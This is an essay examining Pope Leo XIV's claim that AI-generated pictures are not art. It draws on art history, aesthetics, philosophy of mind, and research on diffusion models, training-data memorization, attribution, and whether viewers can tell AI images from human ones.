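In 1503 Isabella d'Este, the marchioness of Mantua, commissioned Perugino to paint a battle between Love and Chastity. She told him which gods to include and what they should be doing, and sent him a drawing. He could leave out minor figures if there were too many, but he was not to add any. Perugino is still credited as the painter, although Isabella specified far more than most people do when they use an image generator.

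A defender of Leo can argue from this that a person who writes prompts is a patron. Patrons choose the subject, send back drafts and decide when to stop, and some have excellent taste. But they don't supply the faces or the fall of the light, and the more of these details a tool supplies, the weaker its user's claim to have made the picture. A generator given eight words supplies nearly all of them, while a brush supplies almost none. Calling both of them tools is accurate, but it hides this difference, which is central to the argument. Even Aquinas's account of instruments, which otherwise suits the defenders of AI art, requires the finished work to resemble an idea in the user's mind.

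The defenders have a good reply. Another person, Perugino, made Isabella's painting, so he was its artist. Leo, who insists that machines experience nothing, and the American courts both deny that a generator is a person, so if a generated picture has an artist at all, the user is the obvious candidate.

However, the user is not the maker just because no one else is. A hiker who finds a stone shaped like a horse did not carve it, even though no one else did either. Parts of a generated picture may have no maker, or may have thousands of very distant ones among the artists whose pictures were used to train the model. Comparing the user with a film director, who also leaves the acting and the sets to others, does not help much. Actors and set builders are people, so a film contains a great deal of human work even without the director's share.

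The patron argument is weakest against artists who give up control on purpose. John Cage tossed coins to compose *Music of Changes* in 1951, and it is still his piece. Spadaro accepted something like this in *Commonweal*. He wrote that artists have tried more than once to remove themselves from their work, always by a deliberate and risky act, and that even the author's disappearance was "a signature". He was contrasting artists with algorithms, which take no risks. But an artist who has a reason for leaving the form of a picture to a generator seems to be signing the work in the same way, whereas most people who keep the first result are only saving time.

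In the summer of 2025, St Andrew's, a Catholic church in Salzburg, showed an exhibition by the Austrian artist Philipp Timischl. It consisted of hundreds of short videos of furry animals that he had made with OpenAI's systems, under the Latin title *Dummodo me ames*, "as long as you love me". Kayser-Bril (2025) gives the opinion in *AI Jesus* that the show did not exactly fit the Vatican's guidance on AI. A visitor could reasonably credit Timischl with the title, the choice of animals and the decision to put them in a church, without supposing that he had determined details such as how each animal's fur lay.

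## The case that human and machine creation do not differ in kind

Yavuz and other artists who work with AI can agree with Leo XIV that the machine contributes no experience or understanding, since they credit the art to themselves. A stronger reply is that an image generator itself does the same kind of thing as a painter, perhaps less well, and that Leo has mistaken a difference of degree for a difference in kind.

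### Painters also rework other people's pictures

Leo XIV said that a machine's pictures come from "millions of images created by others", but painters also borrow from other people's images. In 1889 and 1890, while a patient in the asylum at Saint-Rémy, Vincent van Gogh painted about twenty copies of works by Jean-François Millet, mostly from black-and-white prints. Museums display these copies as van Gogh's own works.

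The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* that the mind's creative power amounts only to "compounding, transposing, augmenting, or diminishing" what the senses and experience supply. We imagine a golden mountain by combining gold and a mountain, both of which we already know. Hume thought people formed the idea of God in a similar way, by enlarging without limit the goodness and wisdom they find in their own minds.

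If that is all human imagination does, a generator that produces a golden mountain appears to do it too. The lack of new material would not have troubled Aquinas, because he held that no creature makes anything from nothing.

But Hume held that the material must come from a person's own sensations and feelings, which is why he said that a blind man has no notion of colours and that a gentle man cannot form an idea of lasting revenge. An image generator's material is pictures that other people made after seeing mountains. Hume's theory therefore helps Leo's claim about as much as it hurts it, because it reduces imagination to recombining but requires the one who recombines to have felt something first.

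### Boden's three kinds of creativity

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the British philosopher Margaret Boden held that recombination is only part of what artists do. She wrote that a creative idea or object must be new, surprising and valuable, and that people arrive at one by combining, exploring or transforming.

Macbeth combines two familiar ideas when he describes sleep as knitting up a ravelled sleeve. An Impressionist who paints another riverbank explores what an existing style allows. To transform a style, an artist has to change one of its rules. In an article for IAI, a philosophy website, Boden gave the example of Picasso's *The Weeping Woman* (1937). A traditional portrait in profile shows only one eye because the painter keeps to a single viewpoint. Cubism dropped that convention, so Picasso could put both of the woman's eyes on the same side of her face.

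Boden (2009) thought computers had already done all three, or at least appeared to. *Computer Models of Creativity* discusses AARON, a drawing program that the abstract painter Harold Cohen developed over several decades. Cohen called himself a first-class colourist and AARON a world-class one, and admitted that he would not have had the courage to use some of its colour schemes. That makes it hard to give Cohen all the credit. AARON also worked from rules that Cohen wrote, not from millions of other people's pictures, so Leo's description of machine output doesn't fit it, although he would presumably say that AARON lacked the spark too.

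Her estimate of which kind is hardest for a computer is out of date. In 2009 she thought it was combining, because no program had the stock of concepts an adult builds up over a lifetime. One of her examples was a cartoon that showed Ken Livingstone, then mayor of London, as a newt, which amused readers who knew how fond he was of newts. Image generators can now draw a man with a newt's crest and tail from a one-line request, but the person who writes the request has already thought of the joke.

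Breaking the rules of a style was fairly easy for a program. In 1991 Karl Sims described one that made random changes to its own instructions for producing images. It displayed twelve images at a time, and a person picked one or two from which it bred the next twelve. Some of these looked nothing like their parents. Boden thought the hard part was judging which changes were worth keeping, which Sims's program left to a person.

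A defender of Leo can reply that any faulty program might put two eyes on one side of a face, but it took painters to see what they could do with the idea and develop it. Developers can train a system to score pictures by how much people are likely to enjoy them, but the scores then reflect the taste of whoever supplied the ratings. Leo had a similar objection to search engines, which tend to give people what they already want.

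Boden (1994), in *Precis of The creative mind*, separated the question of whether a computer could *appear* creative from the question of whether it could *really* be creative. She answered yes to the first and considered the second a matter for philosophy. In 2009 she still thought the second question had no clear answer, because it depends on disputes about meaning and consciousness, and about whether people could ever accept a computer as part of the moral community. Her three kinds of creativity explain how new ideas can arise, so someone who accepts them can still agree with Leo that a work of art needs more than a new idea.

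### New theorems from machines

Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. AI systems have now produced many of the second kind. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves open since 1991, and with it the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The company announced the proofs in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Three weeks earlier, it had released hundreds of other results with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

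Nobody had written these proofs before, so the models cannot have copied them from their training data. A machine might find a counterexample by trying one case after another, but *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 78 of the 372 results in the earlier release were counterexamples. The claim that machines can only return what people have already made is therefore false. Leo said something like that about search engines, but not about image generators.

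What the proofs show about art is much less clear. A proof's correctness doesn't depend on who found it, but Danto and Levinson thought that a painting's origin helps determine whether it is art at all. People also chose the questions. Leech and colleagues reported that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems. Boden discussed a similar limitation in BACON, a family of programs that rediscovered several laws of physics from old experimental data. Their designers had programmed them to look for mathematical patterns, whereas Galileo and his successors had to think of asking whether there were any.

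The proofs do raise a problem for one step of Leo's argument. He said that authentic art shares the human heart's restless search for truth, and his case needs the premise that only someone with experiences can search in that way. A system that works on an open problem until it has a proof is, in some sense, searching for a truth. Leo's defenders therefore have to rely on the word "restless". An unsolved conjecture may trouble a mathematician for years, but nothing suggests that OpenAI's model was troubled by the 3,600 or so problems it didn't solve.

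They can also point out that OpenAI called its later manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that people still had to convert into scientific understanding. The company was describing the work left for mathematicians, not what goes on inside the model. Still, by that description, a result can be new and correct before anyone understands it.

### Learning within a life

Leo can accept that painters borrow and still deny that they learn the way an image generator does. Van Gogh first copied Millet's prints about ten years before he entered the asylum at Saint-Rémy, not long after he lost his post as a lay preacher among Belgian coal miners. In the years between, he drew and painted peasants from life. At the asylum he compared his copying to the way a musician adds a personal interpretation when playing Beethoven. By then he knew something about labour and illness that he had not learned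 from prints.

Millet's sower is one picture among millions in a generator's training data. The developers run the same procedure on all of them, adjusting the system slightly each time. The system has never stood in a field or been ill, and it has no reason of its own to return to Millet rather than to an advertisement.

A sceptic can answer that much human learning is statistical too. Painters absorb proportions and colour harmonies from thousands of pictures they no longer remember, and Boden noted that people normally pick up their styles of thinking from the culture around them. Engineers could also make a machine's training look much more like a human life by building a robot that carried a camera for years, learned from each day as it came, and drew what it had seen.

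However, if the robot had felt nothing in all that time, most people who agree with Leo would say it had only collected a very long dataset. Van Gogh's years differ from the robot's because they mattered to him. The contrast between a life and a dataset is a good answer to the claim that today's generators learn just as painters do, but only if the generators experience nothing.

### Theories that leave the maker out

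The recombination argument is unnecessary if a work's maker doesn't matter. Several well-known twentieth-century theories seem to support that view, though they were mostly about human works.

The American critics W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued in "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946) that an author's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging a poem. They thought people should judge a poem as they judge a pudding or a machine, by whether it works. A critic who judged the generated picture of a mourner this way would ask what the coat over her arm contributes to the picture, regardless of how it got there.

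In the same essay, however, Wimsatt and Beardsley agreed that the words of a poem "come out of a head, not out of a hat". They accepted that a mind causes the poem and denied only that the poem's success should be judged by what that mind planned. Beardsley later argued that a computer's poem can have a meaning that no author intended. But by his 1980s definition of art, someone must have made the object intending to satisfy an aesthetic interest. On his view, people could interpret a generated picture even if it was not art.

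Leo interprets works in a way that Wimsatt and Beardsley might have accepted. In a passage of *Magnifica Humanitas* that The Art Newspaper quoted, he wrote that Beethoven's Ninth Symphony "can be seen as" a desire for unity, a reading that does not depend on what Beethoven intended. Leo can agree that a work comes to mean more than its maker intended and still hold that it needed a maker.

In "The Death of the Author" (1967), the French critic Roland Barthes called a text "a tissue of quotations" and replaced the author with a "scriptor", who has no passions or feelings to express and only draws on an immense dictionary. This description now brings to mind a language model, but Barthes was describing human writing, and his opening example was a story by Balzac. He wanted readers to stop searching for the writer's life behind the text, and he thought the reader held the quotations together.

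In Barthes's theory no one holds the position of author, including the machine. A generated text is as open to reading as any other, but the theory leaves open whether it is art. Leo disagrees with Barthes more about people than about machines, because someone who thinks that art offers an encounter with another person cannot accept Barthes's account of a human writer such as Balzac either.

The American philosopher George Dickie's definition of art would allow machine output to be art. In 1974 he defined a work of art as an artefact on which someone acting for the art world has conferred the status of candidate for appreciation. He discussed Betsy, a chimpanzee at the Baltimore Zoo whose paintings were shown at a natural history museum in Chicago. He thought the paintings would have been art if the city's Art Institute had shown them instead, but the artist would have been the person who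 exhibited them, because Betsy could not see herself as a member of the art world. By the same reasoning, a curator could turn a generated picture into art, but the generator would not be an artist.

Curators have long shown art made with computers. In 2007, Boden recounted, a gallery in Washington ran an interactive program by Ernest Edmonds alongside paintings by Mark Rothko and Clyfford Still, though in that case the artist was human. Dickie later tightened his theory by requiring an artist to take part with understanding in making the work. If Leo is right that AI systems do not understand what they produce, the revised theory excludes them as artists, but not the people who use them.

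Leo would object that institutions can call the wrong things art. The Church is one of these institutions, since it commissions work for Venice, and Leo asked other cultural institutions to join it in safeguarding what is human. If they all agreed never to present a generated picture as art, then on Dickie's original theory newly generated pictures would not become art, and Leo would have the result he wanted. But he would have got it by persuading people to adopt a rule, whereas he presented the difference as a fact that institutions ought to recognise.

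### Whether a machine could have experiences

If the spark that machines lack is experience, as paragraph 99 of *Magnifica Humanitas* suggests, someone can accept Leo's argument and still think that a machine might have experiences one day. Researchers disagree about whether one could. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2025 that consciousness depends on being alive, and he doubted that computation alone is enough. He thought conscious AI was unlikely on the present course, but more plausible if engineers made systems more like brains or living things. Functionalists hold that the right organisation is sufficient for consciousness, whether in cells or on chips.

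Other philosophers doubt that anyone can soon settle whether AI is conscious. In *AI and Consciousness* (2025), Eric Schwitzgebel predicted that some AI systems will soon be conscious according to some mainstream theories but not others, and that nobody will be able to know which theories are right. Tom McClelland, a philosopher at Cambridge, also defended agnosticism in 2025, arguing that without a deep explanation of consciousness, the evidence from humans and animals cannot show whether an artificial system has it.

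Seth's argument supports the claim that no present system has experiences, but he left room for conscious machines that are more like living things. Paragraph 99 also describes AI systems as they are, not every possible system. Elsewhere in the encyclical, Leo made the stronger claim that no computational system can create a conscience. That claim is about something narrower than experience, since most people think a dog has experiences but few think it has a conscience.

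If Leo's distinction rests only on what present systems lack, it would no longer apply to all machines once engineers built one with experiences. To make the distinction permanent, a Catholic would probably argue from the soul, which, the Church teaches, God creates directly. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing objected that an argument of this kind limits God's power, since God could give a machine a soul if he chose. Engineers would then, like parents, be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates". A Catholic can accept that God could do this but see no reason to think that he has or will.

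Experience alone would not make a machine an artist, just as it does not make a cat one. Suppose that an image generator felt a faint discomfort whenever it had too many requests to handle. Its picture of a mourner would still have no more to do with grief, because the discomfort did not influence how it composed the picture. To take part in the search that Leo described, the machine would need experience that guided the picture, and it would have to care whether the picture was true. If McClelland is right, a machine could meet both conditions without anyone being able to tell. The difference between art and machine output might then still be real, but the artists and curators whom Leo asked to recognise it would be unable to do so.

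## What image generators compute, and whether it matters

Leo XIV described machine output as the result of "statistical calculation based on millions of images created by others". Researchers can check most of that phrase, and it describes today's image generators fairly well. It is harder to say which part is supposed to separate machine output from art, because some artists have used machines that fit only part of the description.

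### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most recent image generators are diffusion models. Developers add random noise to existing pictures and train a neural network to predict the added noise. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and uses the network to remove it a little at a time.

A digital picture is a long list of numbers for brightness and colour. Adding noise turns the original list, x₀, into a noisier one, xₜ:

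xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

Here t is the noise level, and ε is a list of random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The number αₜ falls from 1, which leaves the picture untouched, to 0, which leaves only noise. In training, the developers pick a picture, a noise level and some noise at random, feed the result to the network, and measure its error with a formula called the loss:

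loss = ‖ε − f(xₜ, t)‖²

The network is f, its estimate of the noise is f(xₜ, t), and the double bars with the small 2 mean the sum of the squared errors over the whole list. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to minimize the average loss. This version of the loss comes from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), which dropped a weighting from the underlying theory so that training would concentrate on heavily noised pictures, which are harder to denoise.

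Developers make image generators respond to text by training the network on pictures along with their captions, which are converted to numbers. When someone types "a drowned village", the network estimates the noise as if it covered a picture with that caption. Many systems make the estimate twice, with and without the caption, and exaggerate the difference so that the picture matches the request more closely.

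"Statistical calculation" is a fair name for all this. The Italian text of the speech is slightly inaccurate, because it says the machine generates *a partire da* (starting from) other people's images. A diffusion model generates an image starting from noise, without accessing anyone's pictures. Those pictures changed the model's parameters earlier, during training. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) reports that the widely used generator Stable Diffusion had 890 million parameters and was trained on 160 million images. That is fewer than six parameters per image, while a picture of the size it produces has 786,432 colour values. The model could not have stored all its training images, though it did store some.

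### Why a perfect network would only copy

Suppose that a picture is a single pixel and that the training set contains only two, −1 (black) and +1 (white). Write a for √αₜ and s for √(1 − αₜ), so that the noisy value is x = a·x₀ + s·ε. The estimate of x₀ with the smallest average squared error is the average of the two possible originals, weighted by how probable each one is given x. With bell-curve noise, +1 is e^(2ax/s²) times as probable as −1, and the weighted average comes to:

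best estimate of x₀ = tanh(a·x / s²)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1. If a = 0.8, s = 0.6 and x = 0.5, then a·x/s² is 0.4/0.36, or about 1.11, and the estimate is about 0.80. In other words, there is roughly a 90% chance that the original was white and a 10% chance that it was black, and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. (The network above estimates the noise instead of the original, but once you know one you can calculate the other.)

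The value 0.80 is not in the training set, but it is only an intermediate estimate. The curve gets steeper as the noise falls. When s is 0.1, even an x of 0.05 gives an estimate above 0.999. With a perfect network, every run ends at −1 or +1, never at a mid-grey such as 0.3.

The same thing happens with full-sized pictures. The ideal estimate is a weighted average of all the training pictures, and the weight concentrates on one of them as the noise decreases. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, described this as a feedback loop: getting closer to one training picture increases its weight, which strengthens the pull towards it. They concluded that anything original in a diffusion model's output must come from its failure to learn the ideal estimate exactly.

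If a cruder network's estimates have to lie on a straight line, its best estimate at x = 0.5 is 0.4 instead of 0.80. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (Levine and Weiss, 2026) showed that a network of this kind generates values from a bell curve with the same mean and variance as the training data. Here the mean is 0 and the variance is 1, so the network would produce many greys that were not in its training data, as well as values such as 2, which is brighter than white. Most of its output would be new only because it copies the training data badly.

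### Where the new pictures come from

Kamb and Ganguli wanted to know which failures produce sensible pictures. Many networks estimate each pixel from the pixels near it and apply the same rule all over the picture. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best that a network could do under those two restrictions. If the training pictures are one all-black and one all-white, a perfect network can return only those two, but a restricted network that estimates each pixel from a 3×3 square can produce a vast number of black-and-white patterns. In each pattern, every pixel matches the majority colour of the square around it. Trained on photographs, a restricted network produces what they call patch mosaics, which combine small pieces of many training pictures. This resembles the kind of creativity that Boden called combining, but it combines patches of pixels rather than ideas.

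They then compared their predictions with the output of trained networks that began from the same noise, using small pictures of digits, clothes, faces and everyday objects. The median agreement for the best-matched network on each set was between 0.90 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect. The theory also predicted the trousers with three legs. Late in the process, each pixel depends on an area less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can turn into a leg regardless of how many legs are already there. Agreement fell to 0.77 for a network with attention, a component of most commercial generators that lets distant parts of a picture influence each other.

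Levine and Weiss doubted that dependence on nearby pixels was the whole explanation. They trained several networks on the same 1,000 celebrity faces and started them from the same noise, changing only small details of their design. The standard design produced new, fairly realistic faces. A version that used a wider area of the image mostly reproduced the training pictures, and one that used a narrower area produced distorted faces. Two other changes kept the area the same, but one blurred the faces and the other put features in the wrong places. A network's restrictions therefore have to suit the subject, which is not guaranteed.

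Whether a network copies its training pictures also depends on how long it is trained. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale pictures of faces. They counted a generated face as a copy if it was more than three times closer to one training face than to any other. The networks produced good faces after about 100,000 training steps, however many pictures they were trained on, but copying began only after about 300 steps per training picture. With 10,000 pictures that would be some three million steps, so developers could stop training long before copying began.

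In *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (July 2026), Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli extended the patch theory to networks with attention and to diffusion transformers, a newer design, though only for the early part of training. Roughly, they found that a network's estimate of a pixel is copied when the area it depends on contains enough information to identify a single training picture, and is new when it does not. They also trained networks on parts of a dataset with no pictures in common. Starting from the same noise, these networks produced nearly identical images, which would be very unlikely if each had been copying its own training pictures.

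These results complicate Leo's contrast between an algorithm's errors, which are flaws to correct, and a person's, which can lead to profound change. A diffusion model can make new pictures only because of its errors. If engineers corrected all of them, the model would only reproduce its training images. Engineers choose the design and decide when to stop training, so they decide which errors to keep.

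### How often generators copy

Generators do sometimes reproduce pictures from their training data. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set and generated 500 pictures from each, or 175 million in all. They found 94 near-copies by a strict measure, and a few more by eye. Almost all were of images that appeared at least 100 times in the training data. Google's Imagen copied more often, reproducing 23 of the 1,000 images they tried and, in a separate test, three images that had appeared only once in its training data.

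The searches targeted the places where copies were most likely, so these figures overstate how often an ordinary user would get one. But they may also have missed some copies. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier methods depended on outside help, such as captions or access to the training set. A model could contain pictures that nobody has known how to retrieve. Even so, the great majority of generated pictures are not copies. Removing duplicates before training also reduces copying, according to *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of safety research.

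### What any one picture contributes

A new picture could still depend heavily on one painter's work. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, tested this by building generators from separately trained parts. To remove an image, or everything by one artist, they switched off every part trained on it and generated the picture again from the same noise. They did this with 24 generators trained on between 256 and 162,770 images. The more images a generator was trained on, the less its output changed when they removed any one image, person or artist.

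Dai and Gifford tested two image generators by removing one painter's work from the training data. The first generator, trained on 1,336 artworks, had made a picture whose closest match was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing Campin's work changed the generated picture markedly. The second, trained on 50,000 artworks, had made a picture closest to Thomas Jones's *View of Castel Gandolfo*. Removing everything by Jones hardly changed the generated picture. Someone who recognises a painter's influence in a generated picture may therefore be wrong about where it came from.

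A generated picture is based on the training set as a whole, but often not on any single part of it. Similarly, an election result depends on the votes, though a single vote rarely changes it. Dai and Gifford removed only one image, person or artist at a time, and they accept that larger groups may leave a traceable influence. If someone removed every landscape from the training data, the generator would presumably struggle to make landscapes.

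### The generators of 2026

"Millions" fits Stable Diffusion, which was trained on 160 million images, but it may understate the training sets of some commercial models, which Dai and Gifford put at up to about a billion. The companies that run the leading closed systems rarely publish exact figures.

A more important omission is that current generators also learn from people's opinions of pictures. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (October 2026) describes further training for two advanced generators, FLUX.2 [dev] and Ideogram 4. Votes between two pictures made for the same request are used to train a second model, which scores new pictures. The generator then makes 1,152 pictures in each of 150 rounds, and training adjusts it towards the kind that score well. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) describes a similar method for another generator, with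 one score for visual appeal and another for how well the picture matches the request. This method also penalises the generator for moving too far from the original model, so the earlier training on images still limits how much it can change.

At this stage the generator is learning from its own pictures rather than from "images created by others". The calculation is still statistical, but it now takes into account what viewers prefer as well as what existing pictures look like. Not every leading system uses diffusion. OpenAI described the image generator it added to ChatGPT in March 2025 as autoregressive, meaning that it builds a picture in sequence, predicting each piece from the ones before. Leo's phrase is general enough to cover both methods.

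### AARON and the tulips

The phrase suggests three possible reasons for denying that machine output is art: the machine uses statistics, it draws on an enormous number of images, and other people made those images. Two artists' machines help to separate these reasons.

Harold Cohen had shown in the British pavilion at the 1966 Venice Biennale before he began his drawing program, AARON, in the early 1970s. His rules covered such things as how to close a shape and, later, how a body's joints bend. AARON drew the nearest objects first and kept later lines from crossing them. It chose among the possibilities partly at random and was not trained on any images.

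Anna Ridler, a British artist, photographed about 10,000 tulips in the Netherlands in 2018 and labelled them by hand. She used the photographs to train the generator behind *Mosaic Virus*, a video work that refers to the Dutch tulip mania of the 1630s by having the price of bitcoin control the stripes on the petals. The generator was an older type than diffusion models, but it also learned statistically.

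| | Statistics from images | Millions of images | Images made by others | Machine has experiences, on Leo's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical commercial generator | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ridler's tulip generator | Yes | No | No | No |
| AARON | No | No | No | No |

Leo may have meant only the typical generator. But then a company could escape his claim by hiring photographers to make its training images or by going back to handwritten rules, and it would be strange if either change made the machine's output a different kind of thing. If the claim also covers what AARON and Ridler's generator contribute, it has to depend on the machine's lack of experiences, not on statistics or borrowing.

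People can make art by calculating, so a defender can't easily rely on the word "calculation", even though it also describes what AARON does. For his 2004 series *100 Special Moments*, the American artist Jason Salavon collected sets of a hundred photographs online, such as pictures of newlyweds, and averaged each set into a single blurred image. This is almost exactly a statistical calculation based on images created by others. Few people would deny that the results are art, because Salavon chose the photographs and wanted viewers to see what they had in common. Calculation seems to matter to Leo's argument only when nobody means anything by the result.

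Cohen and Ridler also meant something by their machines' pictures, so Leo could accept both as artists without crediting the machines. With AARON, the artist could be even further removed. Cohen, who died in 2016, used to joke that he would be the first artist to have a posthumous exhibition of new work. If someone ran the program today, its drawing would still follow his rules, but he would not have chosen or even seen it. In a 1995 essay, Cohen asked how AARON's pictures differed from the "real thing" other than in their origin, but for Leo that difference would be enough.

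### The complaint about consent

Many artists object to image generators because companies trained them on artists' work without asking or paying. This objection is separate from the question of what the pictures are. If companies licensed every image, they would answer the objection, but Leo's distinction would be unaffected. Dai and Gifford trained one of their generators on public-domain works by 744 artists, who are owed no fee, and Leo would have no more reason to call that generator's pictures art. Conversely, a painter who copies a living colleague's canvas without permission may wrong that colleague and still produce a painting.

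Some evidence supports the complaint. Of the images that Nasr and colleagues recovered from Stable Diffusion, 35% carried an explicit copyright notice that restricted their use. Another 61% had no explicit notice, but the general terms of the websites they came from may have protected them. These percentages apply to the recovered images, mostly photographs of people, products and logos, and not to the whole training set.

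Dai and Gifford's results make it difficult for an artist to prove that a generated picture depended on their work. If the picture stays the same after someone removes all of that artist's work from the training data, the artist cannot show that it did. This gets harder for each artist to prove as a company takes work from more of them. Courts deciding whether one work infringes another ask whether its maker had access to the original. Dai and Gifford warned that companies that had collected enough material could use this kind of result to argue that they had no such access.

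But the need for consent doesn't depend on influence. If someone reads your diary without asking, they have wronged you even if they learn nothing from it. The difficulty of tracing influence is mainly an argument against paying artists for each generated picture that resembles their work. A fee for using the whole collection, shared among the people who made it, would not require tracing each picture to a particular artist.

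## What viewers can tell, and what they value

Someone looking at a finished picture cannot see how it was made. Psychologists have tested whether viewers can recognise AI images anyway, and whether learning a picture's origin changes their opinion of it, a change called the label effect.

### Telling the pictures apart

In *Judging AI-generated paintings*, Huang, Shen and Gan (2026) showed 356 people six pairs of pictures, each with a museum painting and a close imitation made with Stable Diffusion 3.5. They asked which picture in each pair was AI-generated. People chose correctly 54.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

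Accuracy varied widely between the pairs. Most participants (86.2%) spotted the imitation of Frans Hals's *The Merry Drinker*, perhaps because the generator had smoothed out Hals's loose brushwork. But 67.4% mistook Grant Wood's *American Gothic* for the AI image. Huang and colleagues suggest that the painting's stiff poses and clean outlines match what people expect from a machine, but they did not test this. The study also used only six pairs, and the researchers did not ask participants whether they already knew the paintings.

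van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025), in *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, used 50 pairs, matching lesser-known works by famous painters with pictures from an older generator, DALL·E 2. A group of 137 people did slightly better than chance at finding the AI picture. Another 127, who did not know that any of the pictures came from a machine, simply chose the one they liked more, and they chose the AI picture more often than not. The AI pictures that the second group liked best tended to be the ones that the first group found easiest to spot, so whatever gave them away may also have been attractive. Most participants were young university students, and they saw each picture at only 200 by 200 pixels, which removes nearly everything about a painting's surface.

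People also mistake human work for AI. In *An eye for AI*, Cunningham (2025) showed ten works to 406 American adults, who were right 53.5% of the time. They recognised 66% of the AI images, which means they recognised only about 41% of the human ones. Many mistook digital art by human artists for AI output. Most participants in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) said they leaned towards calling an image AI-generated when they could not decide. Digital illustrators may therefore have to prove that they made their own pictures.

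The largest test of this kind with art dates from 2024, when the blogger Scott Alexander asked his readers to classify fifty pictures. They included works by Gauguin and Basquiat as well as pictures from AI hobbyists, according to his report on Astral Codex Ten, *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed the answers of all 11,123 participants, who classified 60.6% of the pictures correctly on average. When asked which picture they were most confident a human had made, 30% named an AI-generated one. Readers of a single blog are not typical of the public, and Alexander had left out AI pictures with obvious defects.

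Expertise seems to help a little, or not at all. In 2024, *Organic or Diffused* reported that some experts could consistently detect AI images meant to pass as human art. In Alexander's test, people who called art their job or greatest passion scored 66.9%, compared with 59.0% for those with no familiarity. But in the study by Huang and colleagues, the 57 people with professional art training scored 52.6%, not reliably better than guessing, while people with only some training scored 58.4%. Van Hees and colleagues found no reliable link between experience of art and detection.

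Results from studies with photographs vary just as much. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, collected about 287,000 judgements from more than 12,500 people, who were right 62% of the time. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) chose images for their difficulty, and 165 people were right 54% of the time. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants correctly identified 76% of AI images and 74% of photographs, but accuracy on individual AI images ranged from 32% to 99%. Measured detection rates therefore depend as much on which images the researchers choose as on how well people can spot AI images.

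The figures also go out of date. All these studies used generators older than the best ones of late 2026. According to PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025), Roca and colleagues already warned that their result probably overstated people's ability. Viewers can also improve. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, a few examples raised people's accuracy on AI images from 42% to 56%.

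In the art studies, people had also selected the AI pictures. Huang and colleagues generated 120 candidates and kept six, and Alexander drew on submissions from people who make AI art. The results show that viewers often cannot recognise AI pictures when a person has picked the best of a generator's output. This is weaker evidence about whether they can recognise a typical first attempt.

### What these results refute

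None of this refutes Leo XIV, because he held that art and AI-generated images differ first in what they are, and only then aesthetically. The Vatican's 2025 note and Danto had already allowed for works that nobody can tell apart by looking.

The results refute the view that the spark is always visible in the picture, since two thirds of viewers took *American Gothic* for the machine's version. People may still be able to see the spark in some works, or after living with a painting for years. Pavão's participants took an average of 7.3 seconds per image, which is too short to get to know a painting.

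Doing better than chance isn't evidence of seeing a spark either, because the most common strategy in Alexander's test was to look for small errors, such as hands with the wrong number of fingers. That strategy won't work on images without such errors.

Many viewers nevertheless seem to judge pictures as if they could see something like a spark in them. Chen and colleagues found that people judged their own favourite picture to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while 54.6% of other people judged those pictures to be human-made. After allowing for how human each picture looked to people in general and how readily each person answered "human", the difference was 22 percentage points, and it was about the same for AI and human pictures. Among those who most disliked AI art, 47% chose an AI-generated favourite, and 80% of these people believed a human had made it.

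The same thing happens with poems. In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked 230 people to rate ten poems and then guess whether a human or an AI had written each. Five were by poets such as Shakespeare and Dickinson, and five were by ChatGPT. According to Chen and colleagues' reanalysis, people guessed correctly 47.3% of the time and rated the AI poems higher in quality (5.3 out of 7, against 4.2 for the human ones). Yet the more they liked a poem, the more likely they were to attribute it to a human.

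People may treat their enjoyment of a work as evidence that a human made it, or they may enjoy it more because they already believe a human made it. Chen and colleagues also suggest that something in the work, such as an appearance of intention, could make people both enjoy it more and think a human made it, or that people might just want their answers to be consistent. Their data cannot separate these explanations. Enjoyment was still a poor guide to who made a picture in Alexander's test, where 56% of the favourites were AI-generated, slightly more than the AI-generated share of the other pictures.

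Leo told the artists that people urgently need to distinguish human art from machine output. People evidently cannot do this reliably by looking, so they need information about where pictures come from. The clear labels he asked for in January would provide that information.

### What a label changes

Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues found in 2023 that people liked the same paintings less, and thought them less beautiful, profound and valuable, when a label attributed them to AI. De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, has since combined many such experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of separate studies. He grouped their measurements by the kind of response:

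| Response to the work | Studies | Average effect of AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, such as colour and shape | 6 | Small, negative |
| Emotion and liking | 27 | Small, negative |
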